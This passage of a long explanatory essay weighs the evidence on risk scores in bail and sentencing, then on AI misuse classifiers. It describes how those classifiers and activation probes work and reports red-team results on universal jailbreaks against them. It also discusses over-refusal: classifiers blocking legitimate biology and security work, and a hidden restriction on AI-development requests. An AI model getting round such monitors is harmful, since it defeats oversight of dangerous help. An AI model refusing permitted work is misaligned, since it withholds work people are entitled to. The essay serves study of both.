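A systematic review can show whether favourable results like these are typical. In *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019) found 22 studies, covering more than 1.4 million adults and teenagers, that compared people assessed with a tool to people assessed without one. Fifteen of the studies reported less use of custody.

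Only 13 studies provided enough data to combine statistically. The review reports the results as odds ratios, which are the odds of an event with a tool divided by the odds without one. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less common with the tool.

For custody the odds ratio was 0.63. If a court used to detain 50 of every 100 people, the odds of custody were 1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of 0.63 to 1, or about 39 people in every 100. In this example custody is 77 percent as likely as before. The review says 63 percent because it confuses odds with probabilities.

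The researchers rated 13 of the 22 studies as having a serious risk of bias. The most common problem was not checking whether the people assessed with a tool were similar to those assessed without one. The next table shows the combined results with and without the weak studies, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | All usable studies | Weak studies removed |
|---|---|---|
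| Custody | 0.63 (0.48 to 0.82) | 0.70 (0.44 to 1.10) |
| Any reoffending | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02) |

Both results lost statistical significance, but the estimates moved only a little towards 1. The better studies are therefore compatible with either a useful reduction or no effect. Viljoen and colleagues rate the strength of evidence for either benefit as low.

The results also varied greatly from place to place. In one careful study of youth probation at six sites, custody fell from about 46 percent to between 31 and 33 percent at two sites where it had been common, and rose from 8 to 21 percent at one that had rarely used it. A tool might well make unusual courts more typical, but extreme rates also tend to become less extreme on their own. In either case, an average across such sites is a poor guide to what a particular court should expect.

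Many of the studies, like the one in Mecklenburg County, also could not separate the effect of the tool from the effects of other changes. Several were part of the Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative, which combines risk tools with other ways of keeping teenagers out of custody. Its sponsor, the Annie E. Casey Foundation, reported that yearly admissions to detention fell by 49 percent across 164 sites. The tools, the new alternatives and a general decline in youth detention may all have contributed.

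The most useful favourable finding comes from places where custody became less common, where the odds ratio for reoffending was 0.93 (range 0.80 to 1.08). If 28 percent of people had reoffended before, as in Dane County, the new rate would probably be between 24 and 30 percent. These places therefore seem to have held fewer people without a large increase in crime, although some of the underlying studies are weak.

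Only one of the 22 studies was a randomised trial, the 1980s Philadelphia experiment with bail guidelines, which covered 1,800 defendants. With the guidelines, judges released more low-risk defendants, but the overall detention rate did not change. About 10 percent of defendants were arrested again with the guidelines and 11 percent without them, while 13 percent missed court with the guidelines and 12 percent without them. The judges changed some decisions with no clear effect on what defendants did, as did the commissioners in Dane County decades later.

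### Violence and racial disparities

The same research group had earlier reviewed whether risk tools reduce violence, including in psychiatric hospitals (Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson, *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, 2018). The group found 73 studies of how professionals used the tools or what happened afterwards, but only 12 measured violence or offending.

Three of the 12 were trials that randomly assigned whole groups, such as hospital wards. Two found fewer aggressive incidents, and both were on acute psychiatric wards, where nurses can act on a warning within hours. In one, nurses also received a list of things to try with high-scoring patients, such as relaxation exercises or one-to-one observation. The third trial, which used a different tool, found no clear effect. In all three, the staff who assessed patients also recorded the violence, so their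 expectations could have influenced the count.

Of the nine studies without random assignment, two reported a decrease, six found no overall change and one had mixed results. The review concludes that the evidence is insufficient. The explanation it offers for the weak results is that assessing whether someone is depressed does not treat the depression. In one study of teenagers, between 1 and 5 percent of those who scored high for problems with family, education, drugs or peers received help with that problem.

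There is even less evidence on racial disparities. Only six of the 22 studies in the 2019 review examined race, and five of those had a serious risk of bias. In Multnomah County, Oregon, detention fell by 57 percent for Black teenagers and 41 percent for white ones. The tool's designers had tried to avoid racial bias. For example, the tool asked whether a teenager had a responsible adult instead of whether the parents lived together. But the county also introduced alternatives to detention, so the tool may not account for all of the decline.

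In the one stronger study, Stevenson found that the gap between the shares of white and Black defendants released without money bail in Kentucky grew from 2 to 10 percentage points after the 2011 law, partly because of the regional differences described earlier. Viljoen and colleagues conclude that the research can't yet show whether tools widen or narrow racial gaps in general.

### The early count in Kentucky

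One of the two favourable non-randomised studies in the 2018 review came from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures), which created the PSA. In 2014 the foundation reported that arrests of people awaiting trial had fallen by 15 percent during the PSA's first six months in Kentucky. Viljoen and colleagues were already doubtful, noting that the report had no statistical tests and did not allow for other causes, such as a general fall in crime.

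The reported arrest rate was 8.5 percent, but it was 11 percent once all the cases had closed. A 15 percent fall to 8.5 percent implies an earlier rate of about 10 percent, so the improvement had disappeared. Stevenson reanalysed the data and concluded that delays in closing cases had produced the apparent fall. The same research group's 2019 review used her study in place of the foundation's report.

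Suppose, for example, that a court releases 1,000 people and 700 of their cases close within six months. Sixty of those 700 people have been arrested again, or just under 9 percent. The other 300 cases take longer, which gives the defendants more time to be arrested, and a new arrest may itself delay the old case. If 50 of the 300 are eventually arrested, the true rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11 percent. An analyst who counts only the cases that closed within six months will get the lower figure. Comparing it with complete figures from an earlier year can make a new policy look successful even if it had no effect.

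Developers, funders and agencies often publish the first results because they have the data and want to know quickly whether a project is working. Their figures then circulate for years before anyone checks them. Virginia's sentencing commission reported that diversion from custody rose by about 30 percent at its six pilot sites and 4 percent elsewhere, but the later statewide study found no detectable reduction in incarceration. A study in Lucas County, Ohio, reported that rearrests fell from 20 to 10 percent after the county adopted the PSA. However, it did not state the follow-up period, and the 2019 review rated its risk of bias as serious.

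A study can be right even if the tool's developer funded it. Arnold Ventures also paid for the Mecklenburg evaluation, which attributed most of the change in bail to things other than the PSA. That study followed every case for 18 months and counted new charges within one year of each arrest, whether or not the original case had closed. By the one-year measure, 41.9 percent of people arrested in December 2014 faced a new charge, compared with a predicted 39.8 percent.

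## How judges use and override the scores

A score can improve outcomes only if judges follow it in the right cases. In Dane County, showing commissioners the PSA reduced their disagreements with it by only about a fifth. An override may improve a decision if the judge knows something important that the formula leaves out, but it may worsen the decision if the judge is reacting to something irrelevant.

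### Advice in the laboratory

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two experiments from 2019 in which people predicted reoffending with an algorithm's help. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice. Green and Chen found that people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm itself.

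A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in 100 cases a person is right 60 times and the algorithm 66 times, and that they disagree in 30 cases. The algorithm must be right in 18 of those 30 and the person in 12. If the person defers to the algorithm in ten of the 30, chosen at random, the expected number of correct decisions rises from 60 to 62. Deferring every time would raise it to 66. A person who deferred only when the algorithm was right would get 78, and the hope behind keeping a human in charge is that people can tell when to defer.

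Participants who already agreed with the algorithm had nothing to change, so the 7 percent figure does not mean that people ignored the advice. In the invented example, changing 7 predictions in 100 would resolve almost a quarter of the disagreements.

Green and Chen also found that advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. But laboratory participants, unlike judges, usually see only the facts that the algorithm uses, so they have little to add, and nobody blames them if a defendant commits a crime.

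### Uneven use in Virginia

The separate study of Virginia sentencing mentioned earlier combined court records with a survey of judges. In 2016, judges gave an alternative punishment to 42 percent of the offenders whom the state's tool rated low risk, but the rate varied widely between judges and between circuits. Most surveyed judges agreed that sentences for these offenders should account for the risk of reoffending, but some were hostile to the tool. One compared using it to consulting a psychic and reported giving the worksheets "very little attention."

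Other judges were not fully aware that the assessment was available, because the state gave them almost no training on it. A strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Low compliance can therefore reflect distrust, ignorance or a shortage of treatment places, and a more accurate score would not fix any of these.

Judges in Prince William County, Virginia, departed even further from the advice of the state's pretrial tool. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) examined 1,990 defendants there in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*. By their reconstruction, the tool recommended detention for 13 percent of the defendants, but judges detained 52 percent. So judges detained at least 39 percent of the defendants against the tool's advice.

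The researchers estimate that judges wrongly detained about 40 percent of white defendants and 51 percent of Black defendants who would have caused no trouble if released. Their data did not record who missed court or committed a new offence, so the estimates come from a statistical model that treats the tool's advice and the judge's decision as two imperfect signs of how a defendant would have behaved. The estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than a comparison with actual outcomes.

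### Which judges beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020, divided among 62 judges, and had actual outcomes for the defendants who were released. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants with a new-arrest score of 6. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

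A judge might override the tool because she is more lenient than the people who designed it, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the difference is M for those 80 minus M for the 80 with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does gets a difference of zero, however lenient the judge is. A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

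The selective labels problem arises again, because the judge will have jailed some of the algorithm's 80. The researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges largely by chance. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. At low scores this took little guesswork, because some judges did release everyone.

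An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

There is strong evidence that most judges do worse, but weaker evidence that some do better. The margin of error on the 90 percent estimate runs from about 78 to 100 percent, so it is possible that no judges do better. Still, the differences between judges seem to be real, since those who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

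Money bail may partly explain how experienced judges could do worse than chance. The study counts defendants who cannot pay bail as detained, so if bail is $500, a low-risk defendant without the money stays in jail while a high-risk defendant who has it is released. The tool's report does not include what a defendant can afford. For defendants with the same score, the weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the stronger ones, and they did particularly badly in those cases. Some of their apparent mistakes about risk may have come from misjudging who could pay.

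### What the better judges do differently

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and they used the facts in the formula in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues looked for what else mattered by training a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than their model, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests that the stronger judges knew something useful that the formula left out.

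The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave less weight to warnings from pretrial staff, for example about a threat to a victim, even though these did predict misconduct. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges cared more about defendants' mental health, drug use and money, and more often ordered treatment or supervision.

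After weaker judges handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though such an arrest gives almost no information about the next defendant. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

The stronger judges would be hard to identify in advance, because experience, party, gender and having a law degree did not predict who they were. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but this finding is tentative because there were only 62 judges.

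### The same forecast with a new recommendation

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the information it provides about risk. Kentucky's 2011 law makes it possible to test this, because judges had access to defendants' risk levels both before and after the law. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk forecast.

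Court staff in Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 and told the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring did not change. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys the forecast, judges' decisions should not have changed, since they already had the forecast.

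Judges became more lenient. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, among low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk cases. Albright left out offences for which the law directed police to issue citations, so the change in arrests described earlier should not explain the rise.

Part of the rise could still have come from the forecast, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright therefore compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges released those on the lower-risk side without money bail.

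| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk (recommendation differs after the law) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate risk (recommendation is the same) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At the second cutoff only the label differs, and it had 80 percent as much effect before the law as after it. This suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. The effect of the recommendation itself is then

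R = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

where L is the effect of being labelled moderate instead of high risk. Albright calculates that L lies between 0 and 8.1 points, so R lies between 4.6 and 6.2. Only 16 percent of people just above the cutoff got release without money bail, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. The estimate rests on only about three months of data from before the law.

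A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly needed a score to know that defendants with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors were low risk, yet release without money bail rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

### Cover for a lenient decision

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face if a released defendant committed a crime. In a simplified version of the argument, a judge releases someone without money bail if

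p × B < q × D

where p is the chance that the defendant gets into trouble, B is the blame the judge would face for it, q is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and D is what that detention costs the judge. Suppose that p is 0.2, B is 10, q is 0.5 and D is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and B falls to 6, the left side drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant. The forecast has not changed.

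Some anecdotes support this. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail killed six people. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may have deferred to the legislature out of respect for its view. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but people often accept a default to avoid even a small effort. The data end in mid-2013, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted, though the statewide rise in release without money bail did later fade.

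If political cover does matter, it probably matters more to some judges than to others. Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, possibly because it gave them less political cover.

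Risk scores can also give judges cover for harsher decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often, but their decisions were not noticeably better, since misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

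The choice of cutoff was also a policy decision. Kentucky recommended release without money bail in about 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. A cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. Officials can make a court more lenient or more severe by moving the cutoff, without improving the forecast.

### Would automation have delivered the gains?

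Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in the city they studied, with no overrides by judges and as many people jailed as before, would prevent about 300 missed court dates and new offences a year and reduce misconduct among released defendants by about 15 percent. This reduction is substantial but smaller than the 24.7 percent in the New York simulation, which used a different algorithm and outcome measure.

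The researchers also argue that the city could release everyone and still have a lower misconduct rate, 14.7 percent instead of 15.9. But that rate covers only people who are released, so it can fall even when more people miss court or are arrested. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or were arrested. If the city released all 100, about 15 would, so the case for doing so is that it would free 17 more people, not that it would reduce crime.

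Automation would discard what good judges know, but in this city the loss would be small. The stronger group lowered misconduct by about 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, and the weaker group raised it by 3.5. Since judges raised misconduct by 2.4 points on average, the stronger group must have handled roughly a fifth of the cases. Automating only the weaker judges' decisions would therefore lower misconduct by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 for automating every decision. That difference probably overstates the benefit of keeping the stronger judges, because they were identified and evaluated using the same data.

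But judges in this city had little chance to learn anything the report left out. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. Prosecutors almost never attended. A judge who hears from both lawyers and questions the defendant may have much more to add. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations alone produced more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

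The Dane County result differs partly because the comparison there included the county's choice of when to recommend cash bail, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared only the ranking of defendants. A court that automates its decisions adopts both the ranking and the cutoff. In Prince William County, this would have reduced detention from 52 to 13 percent, a drastic change of policy however accurate the tool was.

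Judges may also have legitimate aims that the score ignores. The mid-Atlantic city is a favourable place to test automation because the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. At least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group the researchers checked by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. So leniency towards one of these groups does not explain the result, though a preference based on something else, such as family circumstances, might. The argument for automation is much weaker in sentencing, where judges may consider guilt and maturity as well as risk. Virginia's judges did so when they were lenient to young offenders.

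Automating bail decisions might therefore have delivered some of the promised gains, but only where the law sets a narrow aim and officials choose a sensible cutoff. A court could also remove judges' discretion for only some defendants, such as those at the extremes of risk, as in Rambachan's more successful simulation. Or judges could be required to get a second opinion before jailing a low-risk defendant.

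### Human review of automated flags

AI companies that have staff review flagged accounts must also decide how much discretion to allow them. Court research gives no reason to assume that reviewers will either approve whatever the software flags or resist it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, but the Kentucky study shows that a recommendation can change many decisions even when judges already know the forecast.

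The override rate also doesn't show whether review works. Suppose software flags 1,000 accounts, and 20 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would dismiss 980 flags. A careless reviewer who dismissed all 1,000 would have nearly the same override rate and be right 98 percent of the time, but would miss every dangerous account.

To tell the two apart, a company could mix in test cases whose correct answers it already knows, which avoids the selective labels problem. It could also assign flags to reviewers at random and compare the results of reviewers who dismiss similar shares of their flags, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate.

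Fear of blame may influence reviewers as it does judges. A reviewer who clears an account could lose their career if its owner later attacks someone, but may face no consequences for banning a harmless user. A company could measure the influence of a suggested action by showing some reviewers only the risk score and others the same score with "ban" or "dismiss" beside it. It could also check whether reviewers ban more harmless users in the days after a widely reported attack.

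## The evidence for misuse classifiers on AI models

Human reviewers see only the conversations that software has flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about how well that software detects dangerous requests, but much less about whether it prevents harm.

### How a classifier reads a conversation

Anthropic's early classifiers blocked only a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's answer without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design in which a single classifier processes the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, and assesses each new piece of text in light of everything before it. This context matters because instructions for heating a liquid may be harmless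 in a conversation about cooking but dangerous in one about nerve agents.

A classifier that can do this takes a lot of computing to run on every conversation, so the researchers first screened conversations with one that needs less. In one version, the first classifier passed about 10 percent of traffic to the better one, which made the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computing, so the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying anyone.

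In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal state instead of its text. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the text looks harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the score over several consecutive tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to flag a whole answer. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The complete system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power that the single classifier needed.

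OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk categories. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, also have classifiers that read activations. When one of them detects a possible problem, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether it can continue.

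Other software checks for misuse after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation it has just had. It reports whether the user asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. The assessment comes too late to block the answer, but it helps staff find accounts that need attention.

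### From a written policy to a threshold

Anthropic's classifiers are trained using a written constitution, so a harmless request can be blocked either because the classifier misclassified it or because the policy was correctly applied to someone with a good purpose. When Anthropic revised its biology safeguards in August 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail. But the policy still restricts virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher may be working as intended.

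Developers choose the threshold separately. Cunningham and colleagues based theirs on the burden on users, setting it for several of their systems to flag 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the classifier would flag the ten with the highest scores, regardless of how many were dangerous. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic based the threshold on the risk instead and chose a wide safety margin.

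### Accuracy on test sets

The table shows some of the main published results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether two OpenAI models with their safeguards in place refused dangerous biology requests and answered harmless ones. OpenAI reported the results in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System tested | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly stopped or flagged | Tester |
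|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | 94.8% | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cybersecurity | 80.6% | Not given | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, biology | 66.2% | 1% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | 82.9% | 4.7% | SecureBio |
| Fable 5 self-assessment, all misuse | 78% | 1% | Anthropic |

The first two rows are hard to interpret, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100 percent. OpenAI also deliberately made its test difficult by mixing borderline cases from real traffic with cases from its investigators and artificial examples. The monitor may therefore do better on ordinary requests than these figures suggest.

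The two biology results for GPT-5.6 differ by almost 29 percentage points. OpenAI tested whether its monitor enforced OpenAI's own policy, while SecureBio decided which requests a model should refuse. OpenAI may have meant to allow some of the requests that the model answered. SecureBio also notes that the answers it counted as failures varied in risk.

Astra caught more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but also refused more harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplifying assumption, each model's two rates imply an AUC of about 0.97. So Astra's safeguards seem to have been stricter rather than better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

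An AUC of 0.97 would be far above the 0.57 to 0.75 that the better studies of sentencing tools found, but the tasks are very different. A classifier assesses existing text, while a risk score predicts what a person will do months or years later.

The result in the last row has a weakness similar to that of measuring crime by arrests. Zhang and colleagues had no independent record of which conversations were harmful, so they compared Claude's self-assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. Claude caught 94 percent of the cases the classifier rated high priority. But if both systems miss the same kind of misuse, the comparison will not reveal it.

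### Expert stress tests

Determined attackers look for requests that nobody thought to include in a test set, so developers pay experts to try to get past their safeguards. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most of the forbidden requests in a field.

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded the answers. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five answers that were at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

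| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The rate halved with the new design, but the numbers are small. Even if the first two systems were equally strong, the second would have had two or fewer of their 15 combined vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance.

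The final system, which included the probe, had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities. The researchers report that in more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is encouraging, but the result depends on who did the testing. Testers in the company's reward programme had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

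The difference between testers was even larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model completed 83 percent of a set of hacking tasks with blocking turned off, 10 percent with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. But the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

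Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. But real attackers need to succeed only once, and they may have more time. For GPT-6 Astra, four private testing companies with similar access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

Even when testers find a weakness, people can disagree about how much it matters. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for such findings. The draft criteria are how far the technique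 takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

### Refusals on real traffic

A company can more easily measure how often a classifier blocks ordinary users, because it can run the classifier on real conversations and count the refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, used a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is so small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

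Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which the classifier reads live traffic and records what it would have blocked but takes no action. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate was at most slightly lower. These figures come from Anthropic's own staff, the only people with access to the traffic.

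Fable 5's classifiers intervened far more often at launch, in up to 5 percent of sessions. The two rates are not directly comparable, since a session can contain many exchanges. They probably differ mainly because Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity, while the classifier in the shadow test looked for help with weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those for its earlier models. A count of blocked requests can't show whether the new safeguards catch more attacks, have a lower threshold for blocking, or face more attempts because the model is more capable.

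### Has harm fallen?

No published study appears to measure whether a misuse classifier reduced harm. The evidence on accuracy, stress tests and refusals resembles the validation studies of risk scores. It includes no equivalent of the Dane County trial, or even of Kentucky's before-and-after studies.

It is unclear how many outcomes the classifiers change. In OpenAI's tests of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3 percent of the time without a monitor, and GPT-6 Astra did so 99.8 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests, a perfect monitor could therefore improve at most 57 answers from Sol and two from Astra. A monitor could improve more answers when users have found a way to make the main model comply, but nobody outside the companies knows how often that happens.

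In 2026 OpenAI wrote that, based on "retrospective testing", it believed its production safeguards would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the New York bail simulation, this kind of test replays past events with one decision changed and everything else held fixed. It can suggest that a safeguard would have blocked the recorded steps, but not what would have happened after the block.

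Another kind of evidence is misuse that the companies discover. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Discovering it is a real benefit if Anthropic then stopped the misuse. Refusal rates and test-set scores would not have shown that the other methods were missing it.

The general trend in misuse is no more informative. Zhang and colleagues write that in 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. By September 2026, criminal groups and political hackers were running similar campaigns. The classifiers may have failed to prevent this, or attacks might have spread faster without them. Models became much more capable over the same period, so we can't tell which is true from a simple comparison over time.

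Outcomes are also harder to observe for misuse classifiers than for risk assessments in court, where records show which released defendants were arrested again. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of whether any classifier works. Cyberattacks happen often enough for counts to be useful, but victims often do not know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

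### Biologists, security researchers and AI developers

These classifiers mainly burden people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that is given only the text of a conversation often can't distinguish such a researcher from someone with bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

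An overall refusal rate does not show this concentration. Suppose a classifier blocks 1 percent of all requests, and biologists send 2 percent of all requests but half of the blocked ones. The classifier then blocks a quarter of biologists' requests and only about one in 200 of everyone else's.

OpenAI measured a similar burden on security researchers. It gave its models authorised defensive tasks, first with standard safeguards and then with the looser ones it offers approved users as Daybreak Blue. The table shows how often the models completed two kinds of task.

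| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, approved | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders use the first kind of task to decide which flaws to fix first. Defenders without approval can expect Astra to complete it about one time in 40. The figures measure how much help the safeguards withhold, but not how much security suffers, because defenders may have other tools or do the work themselves.

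When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it limited some requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). That share is small, but AI developers who don't know about a restriction can't report a mistake or take their work elsewhere.

Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible. In a statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests and cause fewer false positives. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Visible safeguards may therefore be less accurate, though in this case Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to put accuracy first.

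### Trusted access

Companies try to reduce these burdens by giving approved users a less restricted service. Approval relies on information about the user that the classifier lacks. A request from a known vaccine laboratory is less worrying than the same request from an anonymous account. An earlier Anthropic document describes staff vetting such users by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate and follows the company's policies, and how well it protects its information.

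The schemes have since grown. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company later opened a verification programme for life scientists and worked with the US government on access to Fable 5.1 for biology. OpenAI runs separate schemes for biology and cybersecurity. The biology scheme is for organisations. Individual security researchers can apply to the cybersecurity scheme by verifying their identity, and they must turn on extra account protection.

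OpenAI still monitors approved users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a broader cybersecurity test. These limits matter because an attacker might steal an approved user's account, a risk OpenAI plans for.

Vetting also creates a new kind of false positive, a legitimate researcher who can't get approved. A university laboratory can show its safety procedures and sign an agreement. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a country that the company considers risky may find this much harder, even if their work is harmless. Judging whether a scheme solves the problem would require knowing how many legitimate researchers apply, how many are approved and how long they wait.

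### When a flag raises the question of calling the police

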